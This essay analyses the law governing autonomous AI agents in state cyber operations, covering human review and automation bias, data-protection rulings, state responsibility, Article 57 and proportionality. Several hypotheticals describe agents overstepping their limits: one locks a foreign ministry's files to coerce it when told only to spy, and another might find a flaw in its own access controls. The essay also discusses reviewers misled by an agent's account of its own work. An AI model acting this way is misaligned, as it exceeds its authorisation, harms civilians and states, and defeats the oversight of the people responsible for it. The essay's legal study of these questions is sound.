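Mitchell and colleagues don't accept that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people something to read, while an agent prompts them for permission to act. They agree that better explanations would help but point out that explanations can be wrong and can steer the reader. Bono's planted reasons were explanations of this kind.

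Two of their remedies would suit a military or intelligence unit. Reviewers could write down their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation, as the West Point cadets in effect did. Supervisors could also plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. A unit that did this for six months would know whether its approvals reflected real judgment, which no one knows about the approvals the spies gave in 2025.

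### When a recommendation helps

People can decide well with a machine's advice, and sometimes better than they would alone. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts correctly cleared 86% of the emails that both the agent and the experts considered harmless, while analysts working alone cleared 65%. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people without security training classified phishing emails and network intrusions more accurately with a language model's help. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* summarises another study, of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, but analysts who worked with it could save effort and write clearer, more consistent summaries.

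The case for decision support is strongest when the person has time and a source of information that the software did not write. Suppose an agent recommends disabling a server because it handles military fuel orders. An officer with two hours can ask an intelligence analyst who else uses the server, look at a sample of the traffic and come back with questions. The agent has shortened the search and left the judgement to the officer. An officer with only two minutes and the agent's summary can check little except whether the summary makes sense.

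Lawyers disagree about how much judgement such systems leave to commanders. Anna Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that the law of armed conflict assumes a rational person in control of neutral tools, and that it is wrong about both the person and the tools. Software influences what its users notice and how they classify it. She gives the example of a system that looks for threats in the way people walk and flags a civilian with a disability. If the flag fits what the commander already expects, nobody questions it. She doubts that time limits and other rules forcing people to engage with the output will be enough, because the system's assumptions were built in long before the commander saw it.

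Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful because they think training can reduce automation bias. They attribute some of the remaining risk to organizational procedures that tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Greipl also believes that decision support could improve military decisions and protect civilians, particularly in choices made well above the tactical level.

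Her argument applies especially to cyber operations. A pilot can sometimes see a target directly, but a cyber commander can't tell by looking at a server that it is used by an ambulance service. Nearly everything the commander knows about a target comes through software, so a source that involves no software is usually unavailable. The realistic requirement is a separate source, such as a different sensor, an older map of the network or a person who has worked on that type of system. A second agent that reads the same logs adds little. Relying on software is not unlawful in itself, because the law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available.

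### Where data protection law draws the line

Courts and legislators have faced the same question over loans and job applications. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person explicitly consents. Because of the word "solely", an organization could try to avoid the rule by having a person merely approve the machine's output.

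The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that applicants would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so.

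The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act also allows more automated decisions, provided people can learn of them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

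Neither test sets a minimum time, so a ten-minute review could pass or fail. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the main issue would be how heavily the outcome depends on the recommendation. If reviewers approved 97% of an agent's requests, as Claude Code's users did, a court might well treat the recommendation as the decision, however long each review took. Reviewers may approve so many requests because the recommendations are good. The Court didn't need to decide whether such reliance was justified, because it was concerned with ensuring that applicants could get an explanation and challenge the result.

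The British wording focuses on the reviewer. A ten-minute review would probably be meaningful if the reviewer had separate evidence, relevant expertise and a real chance of saying no, but probably not if they spent the time reading the machine's account of its own work. The spies of 2025 seem to have been closer to the second case.

These tests do not apply to the operations where the question matters most. The GDPR does not cover national security activities, which fall outside the scope of EU law, or member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy. Britain regulates its intelligence services' use of personal data under a separate regime and has broad exemptions for national security and defence. More fundamentally, both laws protect individuals against decisions about them that software makes by processing personal data. An agent that shuts down a fuel depot's server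 is usually not making a decision about any particular person, even if thousands of people lose their heating.

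## Does international law require that a human decide?

International law applies when a state's agent shuts down a foreign fuel depot's server. No treaty sets a general rule that a person must decide on such an act, and lawyers disagree about whether existing rules require it anyway.

Some treat the software as a tool of the state that uses it, so legality depends mainly on what the tool does. Others argue that the rules of war are addressed to people, who cannot hand their judgement to a machine. A third position is that the rules still bind, but some do not work properly when nobody foresaw or intended the particular act. The third fits the rules best, although it overlaps considerably with the first.

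### Software as a tool

Haataja tests the tool view on an imaginary "AI Stuxnet". Unlike the real Stuxnet, which followed instructions written for the equipment at Natanz, it receives only a goal, to disrupt the computers that run the centrifuges, and works out how to do so. Haataja argues that if it caused the same damage, the legal result would be the same. The operation would be a use of force because it wrecked machinery, and an unlawful intervention because its makers meant to coerce Iran. The state that launched the software bears the risk that it behaves unexpectedly.

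He relies on the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. According to its commentary on state responsibility, "it is only the act of a State that matters" unless a rule itself contains a mental element. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding account of the law on cyber operations, takes the same approach to sovereignty, concluding that a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident.

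States disagree about how serious the effects of a cyber operation must be to violate sovereignty. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems is a violation. New Zealand requires more than that, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. An agent that passes through a thousand foreign servers on its way to a target might therefore commit a thousand violations or none, depending on which view applies, and so might a human hacker who took the same route.

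Intervention does require intent, but the tool view can still apply because the relevant intent is the state's purpose in using the software. Nobody needs to have intended the specific technical effects. If the imaginary Stuxnet also disrupted enrichment in a third country, Haataja would find no unlawful intervention there, because nobody meant to coerce that country. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, takes a similar view of how autonomy affects the rules on sovereignty and intervention.

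The great advantage of this approach is that no state can escape responsibility by blaming its software.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, carries the argument into the law of armed conflict, where it is more controversial. He discusses Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty provision on precautions in attack. In his reading, Article 57 prescribes an analysis that somebody or something must complete, and it does not require human judgement. Software may one day do that analysis as well as people do, or better. (He had already published an article called *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict*.)

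Existing weapons support him to some extent. Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that also serves as a missile, can circle for up to nine hours over an area that a person has designated and attack enemy radars that match its parameters. Some warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. If the law required a person to pick each target at the moment of attack, these weapons would be unlawful, and the states that own them plainly don't think they are.

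There is also a humanitarian argument against requiring a human to decide. Suppose software recognised ambulance traffic on a server 99 times out of 100, while an officer in a hurry recognised it 80 times. Requiring the officer to decide would then harm the people the rule was meant to protect. But Jensen's claim is about the future, and he does not show that any system can already do the whole analysis. He also excludes "cognitive" weapons, a vaguely defined category that might well include today's agents.

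### Rules addressed to people

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that states and armed groups are abstractions, so they can comply with the law only through what people decide and do. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's contribution is good enough for that purpose. The ICRC's reason is that terms such as "military objective" call for judgements about context and values that nobody can reduce entirely to numbers.

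In the ICRC's view, existing law requires people to make a judgement when they activate an autonomous weapon. The ICRC does not say that the law also requires a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention, and it accepts that some such weapons can be lawful. Commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, and allow for any change of circumstances they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC adds that they can do this only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

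That position depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, even if the strike comes hours later, but it acknowledges that others disagree. To support its view, it cites the treaty on landmines, under which several rules usually applied to attacks take effect when someone lays the mine.

The ICRC developed this reasoning for weapons that sense heat, movement or radar signatures, but it evidently wants it to apply to software too. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, the ICRC says that AI used in attacks, "whether as part of physical or cyber-weapon systems", must leave combatants able to make the necessary judgements. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* also lists cyber operations among the military uses of AI.

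The ICRC's reasoning would severely limit the use of an agent that is given only a goal. A commander who orders it to disrupt an enemy's fuel network would have to assess every server it might shut down. That is realistic if the network has twelve known servers and the agent cannot leave it. If nobody has mapped the network, the commander cannot make that assessment and so should not launch the agent on an operation that counts as an attack. The server that also dispatches ambulances would be a legal problem at launch, even though the agent doesn't find it until three days later.

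The ICRC also distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from civilian objects that become military through use. It considers it difficult, if not impossible, to leave targets of the second kind to an autonomous weapon. A bus, for example, is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, and a weapon activated during that time may strike after the bus has gone back to carrying commuters. Many computers that matter to an army also become military only through use. The army may rent space on a commercial server for a month, share it with a hospital and then move its data elsewhere. Applied strictly to cyber operations, the ICRC's view would leave agents little to attack except dedicated military systems.

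The ICRC's objection to opaque software is less convincing. It argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". Prediction matters a great deal here, but a complete explanation may not. Commanders also rely on soldiers whose reasoning they can't inspect, because they have a fair idea of what those soldiers will do. An agent whose access controls confine it to one military network might reason in ways nobody can follow and still have limited, foreseeable effects. (The controls would have to hold, of course, and an agent that can find new vulnerabilities may find one in them.)

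Dustin Lewis argues more generally, in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, that international law can govern an autonomous cyber capability only if people can understand what it does, attribute that conduct to someone and assess it against the rules. This requirement continues after the operation, because investigators who cannot reconstruct why an agent chose a server may be unable to say whether the choice was lawful. An operation that left good records could meet the requirement even if nobody approved each step. But a reviewer's approval might not be enough if the reviewer saw only a misleading summary.

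Neither side insists that a person be present at the moment of the act, but they disagree about whether an assessment by software can ever replace one by a person. If the agent recognises the ambulance traffic, weighs it competently and goes ahead, Jensen could accept that the required analysis took place, while the ICRC could accept this only if a person had considered that kind of strike beforehand.

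### The wording of Article 57

The text of Article 57 gives each side something. Only one of its provisions names the people who must act.

| Provision | Who must act | What must happen | Does the wording exclude software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Nobody named | Constant care to spare civilians in military operations | No |
| Paragraph 2(a) | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack expected to cause excessive harm | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
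| Paragraph 2(b) | Nobody named | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | No |
| Paragraph 2(c) | Nobody named | Give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, if circumstances permit | No |
| Paragraph 3 | Nobody named | Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | No |

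"Those who" ordinarily means people. Masahiro Kurosaki, a legal scholar whom Jensen quotes, argues that the focus on humans is merely a product of history. He is right that diplomats in 1977 were not choosing between officers and software. But if software were one of "those who plan or decide", it would owe the duty, and hardly anyone wants that result.

Jensen's position works better as the claim that people owe the duty but can sometimes discharge it by using software that does the work well. That is plausible for verification. Commanders must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and they have long relied on sensors and other people's reports to do it. The claim is harder to accept for the decision to launch. An officer who starts an agent has made that decision and must already have some expectation of the harm it will cause, so the officer cannot rely only on the agent to work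 out the harm later.

The words "plan or decide" also count against a strict version of the human-judgement view. Planning can happen months before an attack, and paragraph 2(a) does not require the planner to watch the result. If the law of armed conflict had applied to Stuxnet's makers, they could have performed every task in that paragraph before the software reached Natanz.

How much the officer must have considered depends on whether "an attack" means the whole operation or each strike. If a three-day operation against forty servers is one attack, a single overall judgement might be enough. If it is forty attacks, the officer needs some basis for expecting each to be lawful. The ICRC's reading, that each strike is an attack, seems safer, because an overall judgement could approve a mostly lawful operation that included an unlawful strike on a hospital.

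Paragraph 2(b) is the hardest to reconcile with requiring a human at every stage. It requires an attack to stop if a problem "becomes apparent" but does not specify to whom. If only a person's awareness counts, a state could avoid the duty by having nobody watch. It makes more sense to read the paragraph as requiring software to halt when it detects hospital traffic, even if no operator is watching. The people who launched the software would still have to make their own assessment.

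On balance, Article 57 requires a human assessment before an attack but not a human decision about each act within it. Some states, including the United States, have never ratified the Protocol, although many of the same rules bind every state as customary law. Paragraph 2 applies only to "attacks", so it may not cover operations that disrupt systems without damaging them. Paragraph 1 applies more broadly, to "military operations", but requires care only in general terms.

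### Whose act was it, and was it a breach?

Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, a state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Arguments about autonomous software often confuse these two conditions. When a state's own forces use the software, its autonomy makes very little difference to attribution but can make a large difference to whether the act breaches an obligation.

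The conduct of a state organ, such as an army or an intelligence agency, is the conduct of the state, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. If an army unit launches an agent that shuts down a power station abroad, the injured state needs to show that the unit launched the agent and that the agent caused the shutdown, but not that an officer chose the power station.

Attributing an operation to a state is harder if a private group runs the agent. The group's conduct is the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This test depends on the relationship between the officials and the hackers. If a ministry hires a criminal gang to break into a particular company, the state is responsible for the break-in whether the gang types the commands or lets an agent do it. If the ministry only tolerates the gang, the break-in is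 not the state's conduct, however closely the agent follows the gang's instructions.

What counts as a breach depends on the rule. A sufficiently serious effect is enough to breach the rules on force and sovereignty, and for these rules, treating the machine as a tool gives a complete answer. That approach runs into difficulty with rules that depend on what someone expected or intended.

In the ambulance server example, the army is clearly responsible for the act, but proportionality in attack concerns the harm that someone expected, not the harm that occurred. If the commander expected none because nobody had tried to find out, the army has probably breached its separate duty to do everything feasible to verify its targets. If the staff checked everything they reasonably could, and the server's second use was impossible to discover beforehand, there may be no breach. The same is true of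 a missile that hits a building and harms civilians nobody knew were inside.

Unlike the missile, the agent may have had the information. Its logs might show that it identified the ambulance traffic half a second before it cut the connection. If an officer had seen the traffic and gone ahead, a tribunal would treat that officer's knowledge as highly relevant. The articles on state responsibility attribute conduct to states but have no rule about information held only by a state's software. A tribunal could find that the army should have built the agent to stop or to ask, which again places the fault before launch. It would be harder to find that anyone expected excessive harm. Prosecuting an individual would be harder still, because the war crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires knowledge by the accused.

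Intent can disappear in a similar way. Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI agent to obtain a foreign trade ministry's negotiating position. The agent cannot get in quietly, so it locks the ministry's files and offers to release them if the ministry drops one of its demands. That looks like coercion, but the agency wanted only to spy. If a human officer had done the same thing without permission, the officer's intention would normally count as the state's, because the officer is part of an organ of the state. The AI agent has no intention that the law recognises, so the case that the operation was an unlawful intervention is weak. It may still violate sovereignty, at least for states that accept sovereignty as a rule.

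This is the best evidence for the third position. The tool view is right about responsibility, but it assumes that some person's purpose will always cover the act that matters. That is usually true when the instruction is specific, but software given only a goal can act so differently from what people meant that a rule based on purpose has nothing to apply to. In war, the duty to take precautions reduces this problem because it penalises failing to check. No similar duty accompanies the rule against intervention, which gives a cynical state some reason to keep its instructions vague.

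Causation matters mostly at a later stage, when the injured state asks for reparation. The responsible state must make reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused, but not for very remote consequences. An unexpected choice by the agent should not break the chain of causation, since the state deployed the agent to make choices. The answer may be different if criminals capture a copy of the agent a year later and use it to attack a hospital. Because the criminals made their own decision, the original state's responsibility would depend more on whether it failed in a duty to keep the agent secure.

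### What states have said

States agree on more than their public disputes suggest, but much of the agreement is vague. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2017. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) contains wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus by 18 December 2025. According to the text, the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

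The practical measures are close to what the ICRC wants. A human should assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. But these measures are recommendations, worded with "should", and none of them requires a person to approve each strike.

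Governments also interpret the same words differently. At the group's September 2026 session, according to a machine-made UN transcript, Türkiye declared that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Britain holds that accountability cannot be delegated to a machine. In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, it also argued that human control comes from many safeguards across a weapon's development and use, and that looking only at the moment of selecting a target is a mistake. Britain saw no clear evidence, in the same statement, that existing law was inadequate. Existing law already makes it unlawful to use a weapon that cannot meet the legal standards.

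The best-known national policy is the US Directive 3000.09, which requires the armed forces to design autonomous weapons so that people can exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force. Haataja quotes its exclusion for "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems", and the January 2023 version still excludes cyberspace capabilities. The special review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons therefore does not apply to a cyber agent. But the exclusion does not mean that the United States thinks cyber operations need no human judgement, and a Pentagon policy could not exempt them from international law.

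In November 2026 the CCW's members had a chance to turn some of this into a treaty. The group of experts had adopted its final report by consensus in early September. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to start negotiations on the basis of the draft. It also proposed two additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction to targets that are military by nature. It described such additions as going beyond existing law where necessary, so even the ICRC does not claim that existing law contains everything it considers essential.

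The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW decides by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these technologies. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Members instead gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

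In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account, Løvold (2026) reports that at about two in the morning delegates were still considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The New Indian Express reported the same outcome under a much more favourable headline, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

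The failure doesn't settle what the law already requires. States can refuse a new treaty because they think the old rules are sufficient, which is Russia's stated position, or because they want no further limits. The supporters' case also makes it somewhat harder to argue that existing law already clearly requires a human decision. According to JURIST, most participating governments maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

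The discussion barely covered cyber tools, and the December 2025 text does not mention them. The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the group's 2026 meetings includes a manual of scenarios set in the air, on land and at sea. Haataja points out that the UN's separate talks on cyber security have largely ignored autonomy.

Some cyber tools might still fit the draft definition. The GGE on LAWS described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Despite the word "lethal", a system that only damages objects can qualify. Software like Stuxnet, which found its target and wrecked machinery, would arguably qualify if software can be a "weapon". An agent that copies files or locks a database probably would not, and most state hacking is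 more like this than like Stuxnet. Even a binding treaty in 2028 could therefore leave most autonomous cyber operations under existing rules.

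## How can proportionality in attack be judged when software chooses the targets?

A commander has to judge proportionality in attack only if the operation is an act of violence against the adversary, and governments disagree about whether shutting down a server is one.

### When is a cyber operation an attack?

Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, illustrate the disagreement with a hypothetical case in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025). State A and State B use the same malware against a common enemy. The malware finds targets, adapts to them and exploits them without human intervention. Several enemy military systems stop working, and the failures spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population. State A considers this an attack, but State B considers it an ordinary military operation.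 Both must take constant care to spare civilians, but only State A accepts the additional duties to verify its targets, choose less harmful means and weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

Each state could find support for its position. Rain Liivoja's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (Lieber Institute, 2026) arranges the possible answers from narrow to broad. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) names some of the states that support them. The table applies each answer to two cases. In the first, an agent wipes the software from a fuel depot's server, and staff reinstall it two days later. In the second, an agent deletes a state pension scheme's records but leaves the computers working.

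| What makes a cyber operation an attack | Who takes this view | Wiped fuel server | Deleted pension records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because code is not violence | Nobody in public | No | No |
| Expected death, injury or physical damage | All the Tallinn Manual's experts, as a minimum; Denmark, Israel and Peru go no further | No | No |
| Also a loss of function that requires new physical parts | Most of the Tallinn experts; Ukraine | No | No |
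| Also disabling a system without physical damage | A minority of the Tallinn experts; the ICRC | Yes | Probably not |
| Also corrupting or destroying data | Some states that treat data as an object, a group that includes Germany and Norway | Yes | Yes |

The ICRC holds that disabling a computer is an attack whether the attacker uses explosives or code, though it acknowledges that states have not settled the question. The US Defense Department's manual compares cyber operations with physical ones. According to Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), the test is whether the same effects would count as a use of force if caused by traditional means.

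Even fairly narrow definitions of an attack include indirect effects, which weakens State B's position. The ICRC's example is an operation against an electricity network that cuts power to a hospital and kills patients in intensive care. Wilmshurst and colleagues find some agreement among experts that causing a loss of function can be an attack if it foreseeably leads to injury, death or physical damage. If the "severe consequences" in the illustration included foreseeable deaths, State B carried out an attack under almost any definition. Its classification is plausible only if the harm was limited to things like unpaid wages and dead phone lines.

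State B also has to classify the operation before it knows which systems the malware will disable. The less it has specified about the targets, the less reason it has to expect that nobody will get hurt. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design operations to stay just below the threshold. A state could probably do that with a narrowly programmed tool, but if it gives an agent only a goal, it has much less control over whether the operation stays below the threshold.

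### The duties, from verification to stopping

Suppose a state accepts that its operation is an attack. A commander wants to disable the computers that schedule an enemy army's fuel deliveries. The staff know of forty servers, and a software agent will decide which ones to shut down, in what order and how.

The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. Before launch, the staff can map the network, list addresses and describe what a scheduling server looks like. But as Pouw and Pijpers explain, a server has no visible link to the people who use it, and proxies and similar tools hide who is using an address. Once inside the network, the agent can detect what the staff could not, such as which programs a server is running that morning and which other machines depend on it.

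But the agent may lack the context to interpret those observations. It might log regular messages from one server to a medical supply company and correctly infer that the company delivers oxygen to a hospital. It is less likely to have data showing that the hospital has no other supplier. An intelligence officer at headquarters might know that but never see the log. Recognising the danger to the hospital requires both pieces of information.

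Software can improve an attacker's ability to choose means that reduce civilian harm. An agent can stop one scheduling program and leave the rest of a shared server running. A bomb cannot do this. That ability may also have legal consequences. According to Wilmshurst and colleagues, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) may treat a strike on a shared system as an attack on civilians if its effects are indiscriminate and disproportionate, at least where the attacker could technically have isolated the military part and intentionally chose not to.

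The commander can tell the agent to stop programs instead of wiping disks, and to work at night, when fewer civilians are online. The agent can find out whether the gentler method works on a particular server only by trying it. If it fails, the agent must either use a rougher method or leave the server alone, and if it was told only to disable the network, it will probably use the rougher method. No person will have chosen the means for that server, because the commander chose means suited to a typical one.

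The staff can estimate civilian harm beforehand by working out which civilian services depend on the network, perhaps with a decision-support system. Bobenrieth reports an expert panel's warning that a state automating this forecast must be confident in the data behind it and protect the system against an enemy who tampers with its training data. The forecast is least reliable for software that spreads. NotPetya, destructive malware that appeared in 2017, was apparently aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, but it reached more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries, most of which a study of the intended targets would have missed.

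A running agent can improve the estimate of harm by counting the connections to each server. But much of the harm happens outside the network, where the agent cannot observe it. The agent can record that a connection closed, but not that a pharmacist then could not fill prescriptions. The agent and the commander might not learn about that until somebody investigates.

States also disagree about which outages belong in the estimate. The proportionality rule covers loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. A state that does not count a disabled computer as damaged could leave a thousand disabled civilian computers out of the estimate, unless the outages injured someone or broke something. State A and State B might therefore reach different results even if both agreed the operation was an attack.

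Weighing that harm requires knowing the military advantage, about which the agent often has the least information. Perhaps the commander wants to stop an armoured brigade from reaching a river crossing by Thursday. Once the agent has shut down thirty servers, the brigade may already be out of fuel. Shutting down the last ten would then contribute nothing to the plan, but their civilian users would still lose service. The commander would see that these shutdowns were pointless but may not know that thirty servers are already down. The agent has that count but no information about the commander's goal, because its instructions are only to disable the network.

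The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that a target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Bobenrieth's panel concluded that commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways and determine in real time whether its use is still lawful. Pouw and Pijpers doubt that people can follow an AI system working across several time zones, jurisdictions and layers of a network. They find that people usually remain involved in planning, but that their oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring.

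Before launch, a commander can set a time limit and list the signs that should make the agent halt. The agent may detect signs inside the network, but news of a ceasefire, or of a hospital that just moved its records onto the enemy's servers, may reach only headquarters. Headquarters then needs a way to contact the agent, but an attacker trying to stay hidden may not have kept a connection open. Even if the agent halts, the servers it has already shut down stay down until someone restarts them.

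### The reasonable commander

The law requires commanders to decide as a trained and competent commander would have in similar circumstances. This test leaves room for honest mistakes, and two reasonable commanders can disagree. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note on AI in targeting, Dorsey (2025) emphasises that the decision depends on context and on several kinds of reasoning, including interpreting the law and assessing how immediate a threat is.

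Speed affects this standard in two ways, according to Klaudia Klonowska's account of a workshop in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). The US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held the workshop in November 2025. Because the law requires only feasible precautions, a commander with very little time may reasonably rely on an AI system's output without verifying it. But a fast pace also encourages people to rely too much on the system (automation bias) and skip the check even when they have time for it.

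An investigator might struggle to tell these apart, since in both cases the log records that somebody accepted an output within four seconds. It would help to ask where the time pressure came from. A team defending an air-defence network against a sudden intrusion did not choose its deadline. The commander of the fuel operation may have had three weeks to plan, and if so cannot claim that checking was impossible merely because the agent acted in milliseconds once it was running. The feasible precautions would include everything the staff could have done in those three weeks, such as choosing a slower tool, because otherwise a state could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

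Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited time. The workshop's participants worried that a commander acting in good faith might seek more information about an AI system's weaknesses and find that nobody has it, because current testing methods are limited. Malware that rewrites its own code makes this problem worse. Klonowska suggests that the commander could consult an engineer from the supplier who works alongside the troops and monitors the system's performance. That seems sensible, but participants also regretted that the private sector largely lacks expertise in the law of armed conflict, so the engineer could tell the commander how often the system misidentifies a server but not how many misidentifications the law tolerates.

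Participants disagreed about whether AI poses a new legal problem. Some thought existing law is generally sufficient because they expected AI to change cyber operations in degree but not in kind, with the range of possible effects staying the same. Others replied that the technology is changing too fast for anyone to understand it well or predict its implications, and that there could soon be more operations than states can protect themselves against. They wanted scholars to revisit their legal conclusions as the technology develops.

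Klonowska favours the view that only the degree has changed, as did Bobenrieth's panel two months earlier. But a difference of degree can be serious for proportionality, because the rule assumes that a commander can form some expectation of the harm. If the software's behaviour becomes too hard to predict, the rule still applies, but the commander has no expected harm to weigh against the military advantage. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák make a similar point in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, writing that military AI changes the conditions in which the law operates without making it obsolete.

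The workshop also discussed whose injuries count as civilian harm. An attacker need not count harm to civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, so it matters when their participation ends. Most participants thought that someone who built an AI tool but no longer controls or oversees it has stopped taking part, like a civilian who has planted a bomb and left, unless that person is likely to do it again. They were divided over company engineers who work alongside the armed forces. Some thought these engineers lose protection only while they are modifying or retraining a system, while others thought they lose it for as long as they are available to do so, which could be the whole length of their contracts. Harm to a dozen engineers asleep near a data centre would count in the proportionality assessment on the narrower view, but perhaps not on the broader one.

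### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A piece of malware can disable an enemy fuel server. It has a 95% chance of also disabling 2 civilian systems, and a 5% chance of escaping the network and disabling 400. The state accepts that a disabled system counts as damage. The average is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 400 = 1.9 + 20 = 21.9 civilian systems.

Before launch, the commander sets a limit of 25, and the software checks each possible attack against it. This attack passes, and the software treats it almost exactly like one that is certain to cause 22 minor outages.

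Armed forces have used limits like this for bombing. The "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", which Dorsey associates mainly with the United States, is a number of expected civilian deaths that varies with the target's value. If the forecast for a strike is below that number, an officer can approve the strike without asking a superior. Dorsey objects that such limits, and now AI, turn a judgement about values and context into a calculation. She fears that commanders will merely confirm the result.

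The example supports her in several respects. The attack will disable either 2 civilian systems or 400, not 21.9. The treaty's phrase "may be expected" refers to harm that a person could foresee, which includes the possibility of 400. A reasonable commander who saw both outcomes would probably ask first whether anyone could stop the malware from escaping, but the limit gives no reason to ask this. Under the limit, a florist's website and a hospital's medication records also count as one system each.

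A small error in the estimated chance of escape could also change the result. If the chance were 6% instead of 5%, the average would be 25.9 and the software would reject the attack; the decision changes at about 5.8%. Telling 5% from 6% reliably would take thousands of test runs on an accurate copy of the enemy's network, which hardly anyone would have.

Commanders, however, already rely on estimates such as casualty models, blast-radius calculations and tables of risk, as Dorsey herself notes. Ignoring the numbers would not make their judgement more humane. The average can correct a common mistake, because someone who hears that the malware "usually affects two systems" may forget that it could affect 400. Averages are also informative over many operations. A hundred such attacks would disable about 2,190 civilian systems, compared with 2,200 for a hundred attacks that were each certain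 to disable 22.

That comparison holds only if the malware's chance of escaping is independent in each attack. If the 5% instead reflects doubt about whether the code contains a particular flaw, the malware will escape every time or never. More importantly, the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so a commander cannot justify one excessive attack by pointing to ninety-nine mild ones.

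The reply is right that a number can inform a decision, but it does not show that a preset limit can replace one. Under the casualty limit for bombing, an officer whose forecast fell below the limit still had to decide whether to attack, but could do so without consulting a superior. When software applies the limit, a forecast below it is enough for the attack to go ahead, so a rule about whom to consult becomes the test of whether to attack.

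A programmer could refine the calculation, for instance by counting a hospital's system as 50 ordinary ones. Choosing 50 is a value judgement, which is not wrong in itself, since commanders' general orders routinely contain such judgements. But whoever chose it would not have known what disabling this particular fuel server would be worth on the day. Headquarters can set a higher limit for more valuable targets only if it knows the targets beforehand, and an agent that finds its own targets may find one that nobody has valued.

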